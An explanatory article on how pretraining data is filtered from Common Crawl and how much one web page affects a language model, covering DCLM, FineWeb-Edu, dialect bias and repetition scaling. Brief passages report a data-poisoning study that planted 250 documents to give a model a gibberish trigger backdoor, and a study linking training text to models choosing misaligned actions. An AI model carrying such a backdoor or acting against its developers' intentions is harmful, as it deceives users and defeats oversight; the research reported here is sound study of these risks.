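# What web data filtering removes, and how much a single page affects a language model

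## From web crawl to trained model: what it means for a page to contribute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train these models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, but before training they discard most of the web text they collect. They usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open training set, keeps about 2% of the Common Crawl text it starts from, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). This raises the questions of whether the discarded pages would have improved the finished model and how much any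 single page changes it.

Developers and authors both have an interest in the answers. Developers pay for the computing time to process every page they keep. For authors, whether a company may train on copyrighted work without permission or payment remains unsettled. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) ranks The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft among the most notable cases in this dispute. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, report a sharp increase in the number of websites whose owners tell AI developers' crawlers to stay away. Some writers do want models to train on their work. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, describes publishing online under a stable name as possibly "writing yourself into the future".

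Some people filter training data to keep models from learning certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology (biology that can serve medicine or weapons) from a training set, so that a model anyone can download would lack that knowledge. Whether this works depends partly on how much a model learns from the few pages a filter misses.

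### How training turns text into a model

Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs a guessing game. Jurafsky and Martin compare it with a game the mathematician Claude Shannon used to study English, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software computes a penalty from the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next:

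$$\text{penalty} = -\log p(\text{true next token})$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 nats for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, and lower is better.

The software processes one batch at a time, often millions of tokens from thousands of documents. For each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them), it calculates the rate at which the batch's loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one step. Pretraining a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps. A page directly affects the model only through the gradients of the steps that include it, but every later step starts from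 the parameters those steps produced.

Modern training has three stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents them in unusual detail. In pretraining, the longest stage, the largest of the six models processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Midtraining continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training then made the model a better assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever scored well.

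The stage at which a page enters training matters, because the same page makes up about eight times as large a share of midtraining as of pretraining in that model. A page can also enter indirectly, through synthetic text based on it. About 10 trillion of *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning that software (mostly other language models) generated them, and the team based part of this text on documents from its own web collection. Deleting an original page would not remove any text derived from it.

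### The counterfactual effect of a document

The cleanest meaning of "contribute" is a comparison between two models. Write $D$ for the training set, $z$ for one document, $A(D)$ for the model that a training procedure makes from $D$, and $m$ for some measurement of a model. The counterfactual effect of $z$ on $m$ is

$$m\big(A(D)\big) - m\big(A(D \text{ without } z)\big)$$

It can be positive, negative or zero, and it has no value until someone has chosen $m$.

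The formula also doesn't specify what, if anything, replaces the removed text. A developer can train for less time or put something else in its place, and these are different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one epoch, a full pass through the training set, so that every model processed 550 billion tokens. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, overwrote one row of text in one batch and changed nothing else.

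Chance also complicates the comparison, because two training runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or take the documents in a different order. Speck and Shepard dealt with this by giving each pair of runs the same random seed and checking that the two models were identical, bit for bit, up to the step where the text differed. Each comparison requires two complete training runs. For a large model, that takes too much compute to repeat for more than a handful of documents, so *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), from the AI company Anthropic, uses influence functions, which estimate a document's effect without retraining.

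The effect of removing several pages also may not equal the sum of their individual effects. Suppose ten websites carry the same article. Removing one copy changes almost nothing because nine remain, but removing all ten could have a large effect if they hold the only account of some event. A filter drops every page of a certain kind, so a finding that one page hardly matters doesn't show how much the filter affects the model.

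### Three things a page can have an effect on

There are three common ways to measure how much a page contributes to a model, and they can give different results for the same page. People who say that a page contributes little usually have one measurement in mind, but often do not say which.

Research on filtering usually measures average performance. Mohri and colleagues, for example, mainly compare training sets by the loss of the resulting models, averaged over three broad collections: general English web text, educational web pages and synthetic texts. Other studies use benchmark scores, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions.

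A narrower way to measure contribution is to test what a model knows about one subject. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that add or remove training documents relevant to a particular fact and then test whether the model has learned it. These changes consistently had an effect in the expected direction, but adding documents did not guarantee that the model learned the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it.

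Behaviour covers how a model acts, such as its tone, what it refuses and whether it deceives. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing or adding discussion of AI in the training text changed how often models chose misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with their developers' intentions. Much less text can be enough to produce a narrower behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents, 0.00016% of the training tokens, in the data for a 13-billion-parameter model. The model then produced gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise.

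Simple arithmetic explains how a page can be negligible for average performance and still matter for knowledge or behaviour. Average loss is a weighted sum over everything in the test text. If a subject $s$ accounts for a share $q_s$ of the test tokens, and the loss on those tokens changes by $\Delta_s$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{average}} = \sum_s q_s \, \Delta_s$$

If a page lowers a model's loss by 2 nats on a subject that accounts for one in a million test tokens, the model gives the right tokens on that subject about seven times the probability it gave them before. This is a large improvement, but it lowers the average loss over all test tokens by only 0.000002 nats. The smallest difference in average loss that Speck and Shepard could reliably have detected between two kinds of inserted text, with eight runs of each, was about 0.0013 nats, more than 600 times as large. An experimenter who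 looked only at average loss would report no effect, which would be right about the average but would miss the improvement on that subject.

The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Ordinary test text does not contain the trigger phrase that Souly and colleagues used, so $q_s$ is zero and the average does not change, even if the model's behaviour after the trigger changes completely.

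### Share of tokens and influence

The claim that one page cannot matter rests on its small share of the training data. The 7.75 billion web documents that the K2 Team sorted by quality average about 870 tokens each, so 1,000 tokens is a reasonable round figure for a page. Such a page is one ten-billionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. With batches of 16 million tokens, training takes 625,000 steps, and the page makes up 1/16,000 of the batch in a single step. The models in *K2-Horizon* are trained at the same scale.

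| Pretraining run | Tokens | Tokens per batch | Steps | A 1,000-token page in the corpus | The same page in its batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 10 trillion | 16 million | 625,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 16,000 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 21.9 trillion | 19.9 million | 1.1 million | 1 in 22 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 33.6 million | 450,000 | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 34,000 |

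These are shares of tokens, and a page's share of the tokens is a poor guide to its influence, partly because the penalty depends on how well the model already predicts each token. When the model gives the true next token a probability $p$, the training signal on that token's score has size $1 - p$. The signal is 0.01 for a token the model predicted with 99% confidence and 0.99 for a token it gave a 1% chance. A page of boilerplate that the model can nearly recite therefore barely changes the model, while a page of the same length full of unfamiliar names changes it much more.

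Even within a batch, one piece of text can affect the gradient by more than its share of the tokens. While training a small model, Speck and Shepard replaced a row that held 0.39% of a batch's tokens, and the batch's gradient changed by about 2.2%, nearly six times as much. Gradients from different rows point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged, so the batch's gradient is small compared with a typical row's. The new row's gradient was more than four times as large as the whole batch's.

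A large change to the gradient does not prove that the model learned something useful. In the same experiment, random keyboard characters changed the gradient slightly more than fluent prose did. The effect may also fade. Fifty steps after a single exposure to a passage of prose, the models predicted it measurably better, but by the end of training Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference.

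A page's effect on a model seems to depend less on its share of the corpus than on whether other text supports or contradicts it. The 250 documents planted by Souly and colleagues all linked the same trigger to the same kind of output, and nothing in the other 260 billion tokens was likely to contradict them. Similarly, if only one web page covers a village's history, everything the model can learn about that history comes from that page, even if it is a ten-billionth of the corpus. Anthropic's estimates for models of up to 52 billion parameters are consistent with this uneven influence. For a typical output, a small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, although each individual passage had only a small effect.

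### Quality filters and content filters

Developers filter pages by quality and by subject. A quality filter keeps documents that look useful for training and drops the rest, such as spam, menus and garbled text. A content filter drops documents because of their subject, however well written they are. Both work in much the same way. Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as a function that scores each document and a rule that turns the score into a decision. The score can measure resemblance to Wikipedia, as a test of quality, or the presence of words like "pathogen", as a test of subject.

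A quality filter succeeds if it raises the model's average performance for a given amount of computing power, so a little junk that slips through wastes only a little of that power. A content filter is meant to keep the model from learning some knowledge or behaviour, and the pages it misses may be enough to prevent that. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set their filters to remove too much, to reduce the chance of missing dangerous documents. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, including harmless biology.

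Evidence about one kind of filter is therefore weak evidence about the other, but people use each to draw conclusions about the other. Mohri and colleagues found that with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl reached a lower average loss than models trained on filtered versions of it. They did not measure what their models knew about pathogens, so their result does not show that removing text about pathogens is pointless. O'Brien and colleagues saw knowledge of dual-use biology fall and no damage to unrelated abilities. That result supports narrow removal, but it is very weak evidence about the value of the far larger and more varied text that quality filters discard.

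In practice the two kinds overlap. Jurafsky and Martin describe the widely used C4 dataset as web text cleaned by removing duplicates and computer code and by applying a blocklist of offensive words. Comparing C4 with raw web text tests all of these decisions at once, so the comparison alone cannot show which of them made the difference.

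## How quality filters choose what to discard

A filtering pipeline is a series of such decisions, and a page has to pass all of them. DCLM-Baseline is useful to follow because its developers published and tested each step. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started from all of Common Crawl before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, and kept 3.8 trillion tokens. Suppose one of the original documents is an amateur historian's account of a village that no other page describes.

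### The rules a page has to pass

Common Crawl stores the page as HTML, with the historian's paragraphs scattered among menus, cookie notices and links, so software first has to extract the text. Li and colleagues used resiliparse. Another tool, trafilatura, led to about equally good models but took eight times as long to run. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own pipeline, reports extracting 279 billion tokens with resiliparse and 137 billion with trafilatura from the same 10,000 archive files, so the choice of tool can halve the text before any filter runs. The retention figures below start from extracted text and don't include this loss.

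A small classifier then estimates the probability that the page is in English, and the filter drops the page if the estimate is too low. FineWeb, another large open dataset made from Common Crawl, requires a probability of at least 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

The repetition filter splits a page into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and drops the page if too many of these are duplicates. A historian's prose would pass, but a transcribed parish register with the same phrase on every line might not. The stop-word filter requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight common ones: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Almost any paragraph of prose passes, but a bare list of names may fail.

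Mohri and colleagues ran these filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the same pool and measured how much text each one left:

| Filter | What it does | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English, alone | Drops pages with a low English score | 28.2% |
| Repetition, alone | Drops pages with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words, alone | Drops pages with fewer than two common English words | 50.4% |
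| RefinedWeb stage | Applies all three filters and other similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and a quality classifier to the RefinedWeb stage | 2.1% |

If the three single filters acted independently, together they would keep about 6% of the tokens (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504). The RefinedWeb stage applies all three and other rules but keeps 13%, so the filters must often reject the same pages. For example, a Japanese page fails both the English test and the stop-word test.

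The largest single cut is the English filter, which removes about 72% of the tokens, however well written they are. Much of that text is useful to someone training a model in another language. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built filtered datasets for 20 languages other than English, with a separate quality classifier for each. DCLM-Baseline's 98% removal rate therefore overstates how much of the web its developers considered bad.

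Li and colleagues next removed duplicate text with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the word sequences that the software has already processed. In the version that Gowtham and colleagues describe, the software drops a paragraph if most of it is already in the record, and drops the whole document if enough of its paragraphs are duplicates. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, rules much like DCLM's cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut those to 9.7 billion.

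A retention figure counts every deleted page equally, whether it was one of many copies or the only account of a village.

### What a quality classifier measures

The historian's page has passed every rule and has no duplicates. It still has to pass the quality classifier, which keeps only a tenth of the documents that reach it.

Li and colleagues trained this classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, and half were drawn at random from web pages that had already passed the rules. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that most of this reference set is question-and-answer text rather than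 encyclopaedic or book-style prose. The classifier works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it can pick up vocabulary and phrasing but cannot check whether a historian's dates are correct.

Li and colleagues chose this reference set because models trained on the text it selected averaged 41.0 on 22 benchmarks, against 35.7 when Wikipedia was the reference. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for finding good training data. In practice, "quality" here means whatever raised benchmark scores. Gowtham and colleagues made this explicit by adding a second classifier that scores pages by their similarity to the training questions of nine benchmarks. A page enters their dataset if either score is high enough.

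The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1. Gowtham and colleagues report that the DCLM pipeline keeps every page that scores at least 0.018. Nine in ten pages score lower than that, so a page can be kept even if the classifier rates it as 98% likely to be ordinary web text.

Other developers use similar scores differently. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes applying a version of the DCLM classifier with an extremely low threshold, only to remove noise. Olmo 3's developers trained a similar classifier and used it for upsampling as well as filtering. In one example from their report, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. The historian's page could therefore be left out of one dataset and included several times in another with the same score.

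FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, uses ratings instead of a reference set. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), its developers had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate the educational quality of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce those ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* reports that a cut-off of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens (9%) and a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion (36%). The amount kept also varies widely with the cut-off in a German version. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that cut-offs of 1, 2 and 3 keep 48%, 17% and 4% of the words in a sample from one crawl.

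Other filters look for typical text. They often use perplexity, a measure of how badly a small language model predicts a document, and drop the documents whose perplexity is furthest from the median. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) got similar results much faster by checking whether a document's words are about as common as those in a normal document. When they added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, their filter classed nearly all of the Chinese text as noise. Once the Chinese text exceeded about 20%, the filter began to treat it as normal language. Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model cannot learn Chinese from a few stray pages. It also means the same page can count as noise in one corpus and as good text in another.

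None of these scores measures a page's counterfactual effect. Software can compute resemblance, rated usefulness and typicality without training the main model, which makes it practical to score billions of pages. The DCLM classifier would give the historian's page the same score if fifty other sites covered the village, although the page would then give the model far less new information.

Developers train models to compare filters, but these comparisons test a whole filter, not the effect of a single page. Often developers don't run even these comparisons. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small model, describes a filter that kept about 3 million of 9.7 million candidate records. The report lists the main reasons for rejection but does not attribute a benchmark gain to any single rule, because the developers did not train matching models with individual rules removed.

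### Why the classifier helps

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that training a model on the pages a quality classifier selects often does not make it better at predicting the classifier's reference set. This counts against the common explanation that quality classifiers work by finding web pages that resemble the reference set, which is itself too small to train on.

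Researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with varying strictness, using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. But as the filter became stricter, loss on the reference set first fell and then rose for every set except ARC-Easy itself. For two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

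Their explanation starts from what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier, trained on equal amounts of reference text and web text, gives a document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of drawing that document from the reference set and from the web. A high score therefore requires a document to be unusual for the web as well as normal for the reference set. Suppose that recipes make up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while physics explanations make up 1% of the reference set but only 0.1% of the web. Recipes then score 0.67 and physics explanations 0.91, even though the reference set holds twice as many recipes. A strict threshold would drop the recipes, and the resulting model would be bad at predicting part of the reference set.

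To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The highest-scoring tenth was also closer to the benchmark. Further training on that tenth improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, but further training on all of KnowledgePile did not. They also tried a method that selects web text to match the reference set as a whole. When they used OpenOrca as the reference, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on the benchmark.

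Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of these filters is removing bad text at scale. There is good evidence, at least for small models, that strict filtering does not simply imitate the reference set. It is less clear that removing bad text explains the whole benefit. If it did, the gains should level off once the bad text was gone, but ARC-Easy scores mostly kept rising as the filter tightened to keep only a small fraction of the web. That result fits better with another of their conclusions, that the classifier moves the training text closer to the subjects and style of the benchmarks.

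They also asked whether the score measures quality in any general sense. For this they proposed a test that they call data-conditioning. Write $\mathcal{L}(A(D), D')$ for the loss on dataset $D'$ of a model trained on dataset $D$. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if

$$\mathcal{L}\big(A(D_{\text{clean}}), D_{\text{dirty}}\big) \le \mathcal{L}\big(A(D_{\text{dirty}}), D_{\text{dirty}}\big)$$

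Training on the clean text makes the model at least as good at predicting the dirty text as training on the dirty text itself. This advantage is possible because training is imperfect, and a model may learn more from clean text in the same number of steps. With perfect training, no other text would prepare a model to predict dirty text better than dirty text does.

Nait Saada and colleagues first created dirty text by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Training on less shuffled mixtures usually lowered the loss on more shuffled ones, as the test requires. Classifier scores did not order text this way. When they divided web text into bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did. The middle bands also did better on the bottom 30%, possibly because they were more varied. A filter can fail this test and still improve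 benchmark results, but its score is then a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a page in general.

### Useful text that filters drop

Any score based on resemblance will reject some good pages because they are written in an unusual way. Researchers have looked for patterns in these mistakes. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4's blocklist of offensive words, which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. They tested whether it removed a disproportionate amount of text that mentions minorities or uses dialects of English associated with them, and found that it did for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. *AboutMe* (2024) used website creators' descriptions of themselves to document how filters treat different kinds of sites.

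*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language in versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. By its count, the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters, including quality classifiers, on web pages in African American Language and in the mainstream variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. The educational filter used to make FineWeb-Edu reduced the dialect's share of documents roughly thirtyfold, from about 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009%. The exact shares are uncertain because the dialect classifier makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample of the C4 pages it had picked out, they found features of the dialect in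 fewer than half. Some of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Deas and colleagues did not train models on the different datasets, so they did not measure how much the missing text would have improved a model's understanding of the dialect.

A page's style can change whether it passes a filter, even when the information stays the same. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the original information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7% of the pages would have failed the filter before rewriting but passed afterwards. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since rewriting can also tidy up a badly formatted page. But the historian could plausibly improve a page's chances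 by imitating an encyclopaedia, without adding any facts about the village.

Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifier was trained to reproduce. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria as the language model, and the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The usual gap is probably smaller, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. They also found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier strongly favours some subjects, such as science. Olmo 3's developers reduced this kind of bias by sorting pages into 24 topics and ranking each page only against others on its topic.

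Classifiers can also learn accidental differences between their two sets of examples. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier with OpenOrca as its reference gave higher scores to shorter documents because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages. Removing the short examples from OpenOrca did not eliminate this bias until the researchers also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages in the training examples.

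Simple rules also discard good text, often by rejecting a whole document for faults in a few lines. Gowtham and colleagues replaced some of these rules with checks that delete single lines, and their pipeline kept 16% more tokens than one that relied on the usual document-level rules. But it still rejects any page that loses more than 5% of its tokens to this cleaning, so it could discard a good article because of a long, spam-filled comment section below it.

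## Whether the discarded text would have helped

A page that would have improved a model can still be worth dropping, because the developer could use the same computing time to train on a better page. Whether discarded text would have helped therefore depends on what replaces it. Most filtering experiments keep the amount of training the same and replace the discarded text with better text. In a few recent experiments, training continues until the model gains little more from the better text, and the rest of the web then looks much more useful.

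### Filtering with a fixed amount of compute

Compute is the arithmetic spent on training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a standard model with $P$ parameters that trains on $T$ tokens:

$$C \approx 6PT$$

The number of training tokens, $T$, counts a token each time the model trains on it. Once a developer has chosen the compute and the model size, $T$ is fixed, so a filter can only change which tokens the model trains on.

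Filters do well under these conditions. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and it answered 64% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with public training data, scored 6.6 points lower although its training took more compute. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next-best dataset took about 300 billion tokens to get there. (Guessing gives 25%.)

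*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a report by Apple researchers on more than 500 models, measures the benefit as compute saved. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to the training questions of benchmarks and by default kept the top tenth. To reach the same benchmark accuracy as models trained on these pages, models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed 2.1 times as much compute, and models trained on the original pages without this selection needed 4.7 times as much. Simple rules had already filtered junk from the original pages, so the saving over raw Common Crawl is probably larger.

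In the DCLM experiments, good text was never scarce. Li and colleagues gave each training run a pool about 57 times as large as the number of tokens the model would process. The smallest run used 8.2 billion tokens and had a pool of 469 billion, so a filter could discard 98% of the pool and still leave enough text to train without repeats. Li and colleagues also found that datasets ranked in much the same order at small and large scales, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. But the ratio of pool to training tokens was the same at every scale, so this agreement is weak evidence about how datasets would rank in runs that use up the good text.

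An older experiment found that removing most of the training text could slightly improve a model. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) took a 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl and had a 52-billion-parameter model score each passage by perplexity. They then trained 124-million-parameter models on parts of the sample. Compared with training on the whole sample, keeping only the middle 30% of passages by score lowered the trained model's perplexity on other web text by 0.80%, and keeping the middle half lowered it by 0.97%. Models trained on the most predictable passages did worst.

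These gains are small, about 0.01 nats of average loss. Marion and colleagues also started with a sample already filtered for repetition, special characters and explicit words, so the 70% they removed was not raw web text. It was not necessarily bad text either, since in their larger models, with 1.5 billion parameters, removing passages at random did about as well as keeping everything. This may be partly because models of this size, trained this briefly, gain little from more distinct text.

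Stricter filtering can also make a model worse when good text is plentiful. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of Common Crawl documents. At each level, Gao filtered enough raw text to leave 40 gigabytes, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that text. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Every model had the same amount of text, so a shortage of data cannot explain the fall.

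Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people select hard on the measure. The classifier in this experiment was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A loose threshold mostly removes obvious junk, which many different scores would do well. With a strict threshold, the classifier also discards decent pages and keeps the ones that most resemble the Reddit selection.

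To test this, Gao used a second classifier to measure what share of the remaining documents resembled books. The share stayed level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. A filter that selected for general quality should have raised it, since junk doesn't resemble books. Text resembling medical abstracts started to disappear at even lower discard rates. Li and colleagues got good results keeping only the top tenth of documents by their own classifier, so how strict a filter can be before it does harm seems to depend on the reference set.

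### When the good text runs out

A developer with more compute eventually uses up the text that scores well, and can then repeat it or lower the threshold. Each repetition improves the model less than the last, because the model already gives high probabilities to much of the text.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, put this decline into a formula. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, but they started from a type of curve that researchers also use for language models:

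$$E(n) = a\,n^{b} + d$$

Here $E$ is the error after $n$ training samples, $a$ is a constant and $d$ is the error that no amount of training removes. The exponent $b$ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more each sample teaches. When a sample comes up again after $k$ earlier uses, its exponent shrinks to

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a half-life, the number of repetitions after which the exponent has halved. Each further pass over the same data then leaves only a fraction of the error above $d$. For pass number $j$, that fraction is

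$$\frac{E_j - d}{E_{j-1} - d} = \left(\frac{j}{j-1}\right)^{b_j}$$

where $E_j$ is the error at the end of the pass.

Goyal and colleagues estimated $b$ at −0.18 for the best tenth of their data and −0.10 for the band between the top 30% and the top 40%. If the half-life is four repetitions, a round number that roughly fits their curves, the second pass over the best tenth removes about 10% of the error above $d$. The tenth pass removes only 0.4%, whereas the same number of fresh samples from the lower band would remove about 1%. By then the lower band is the better choice, even though it started out much less useful.

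Goyal and colleagues compared a CLIP model trained on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with one trained on the roughly one-tenth of the pool that a standard filter kept. After 128 million training samples, the filtered model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, when the filtered model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, the model trained on the whole pool had overtaken it. The best share of the pool to keep rose with the length of training, from the top 10% at 32 million training samples to the top 30% at 640 million. The number of useful repetitions may be different for language models, because a CLIP model learns by comparing each pair with others, so a larger pool gives it disproportionately more comparisons.

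Earlier research had found that language models could repeat text about four times in training before the returns fell noticeably. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with a single pass over the RefinedWeb stage it comes from, which is about ten times as large, using the same total number of tokens. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores across several orders of magnitude of compute.

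This worked only with stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the model's parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. In models with 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. A single pass over a larger sample of DCLM-Baseline scored 0.550. Repetition therefore clearly lowered the score, though by less than using the lower-quality text did.

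Fang and colleagues warn that this result could reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, and that a few passes over RefinedWeb would then probably beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports such a reversal in models with 100 million parameters. When the top 1% of the text was only 26 million tokens, lowering the threshold to include more text worked better than repeating that 1%. The best threshold also fell during training. After about 5 billion tokens, a band starting at the 90th percentile overtook one starting at the 95th.

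Loosening a filter can help even when text is not scarce. In the Apple experiments, the best share of pages to keep rose from the top 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs to the top 30% at $10^{23}$. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that this pattern appeared even without repeated text. Larger models may benefit more from variety, or poor text may harm them less.

A developer can also avoid a single cut-off by repeating better documents more often. Fang and colleagues tried this when they had only about twice as much text as they needed, much of it duplicated. Keeping up to five copies of the best documents and fewer copies of weaker ones gave an average benchmark score of 41.2. Using the same amount of text, but with five copies of every document above a cut-off, gave 40.4. The difference is small, but it suggests that weaker documents can be worth including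 once even when better ones are worth repeating.

### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues took this reasoning to its limit by asking which dataset gives the best model if compute is plentiful and the amount of web text is fixed. They drew samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the raw DCLM pool and trained standard models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the full text with five filtered versions. Three used a single rule each (English, repetition or stop words), one used the whole RefinedWeb stage, and one used DCLM-Baseline.

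The researchers varied the length of training in powers of two, repeating the text as needed, and adjusted the weight decay for every run. Filtered text did better in small models and short runs. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered text gave the lowest average loss. Scores on three simple benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, were noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

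DCLM-Baseline's share of the 670 million tokens is about 2%, or 14 million, which is very little text for a model with a billion parameters and may make the comparison seem unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore also gave the DCLM-Baseline models 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version of the sample contains. Models trained on the unfiltered text still performed better once they were large enough and had trained for long enough.

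They then measured how much training the unfiltered text needs before it wins. For a model with $P$ parameters and a sample of $m$ tokens, the crossing point is

$$T^\star(P,m) = \min\Big\{T : L_{\text{all}}(P,m,T) < \min_{T'} L_{\text{filtered}}(P,m,T')\Big\}$$

where $L$ is the loss and the filtered text is the RefinedWeb version of the same sample. This is a demanding standard, because the unfiltered model has to beat the best result that the filtered text can give after any amount of training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the crossing points were roughly:

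| Sample of Common Crawl | Epochs needed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

With 15 times as much text, the model needed about 150 times as much training before the unfiltered text overtook the filtered text. A larger sample also contains more good text, so the filtered version takes longer to run out. Larger models needed far fewer epochs to reach the point where the unfiltered text did better. In models with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text overtook the filtered text on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

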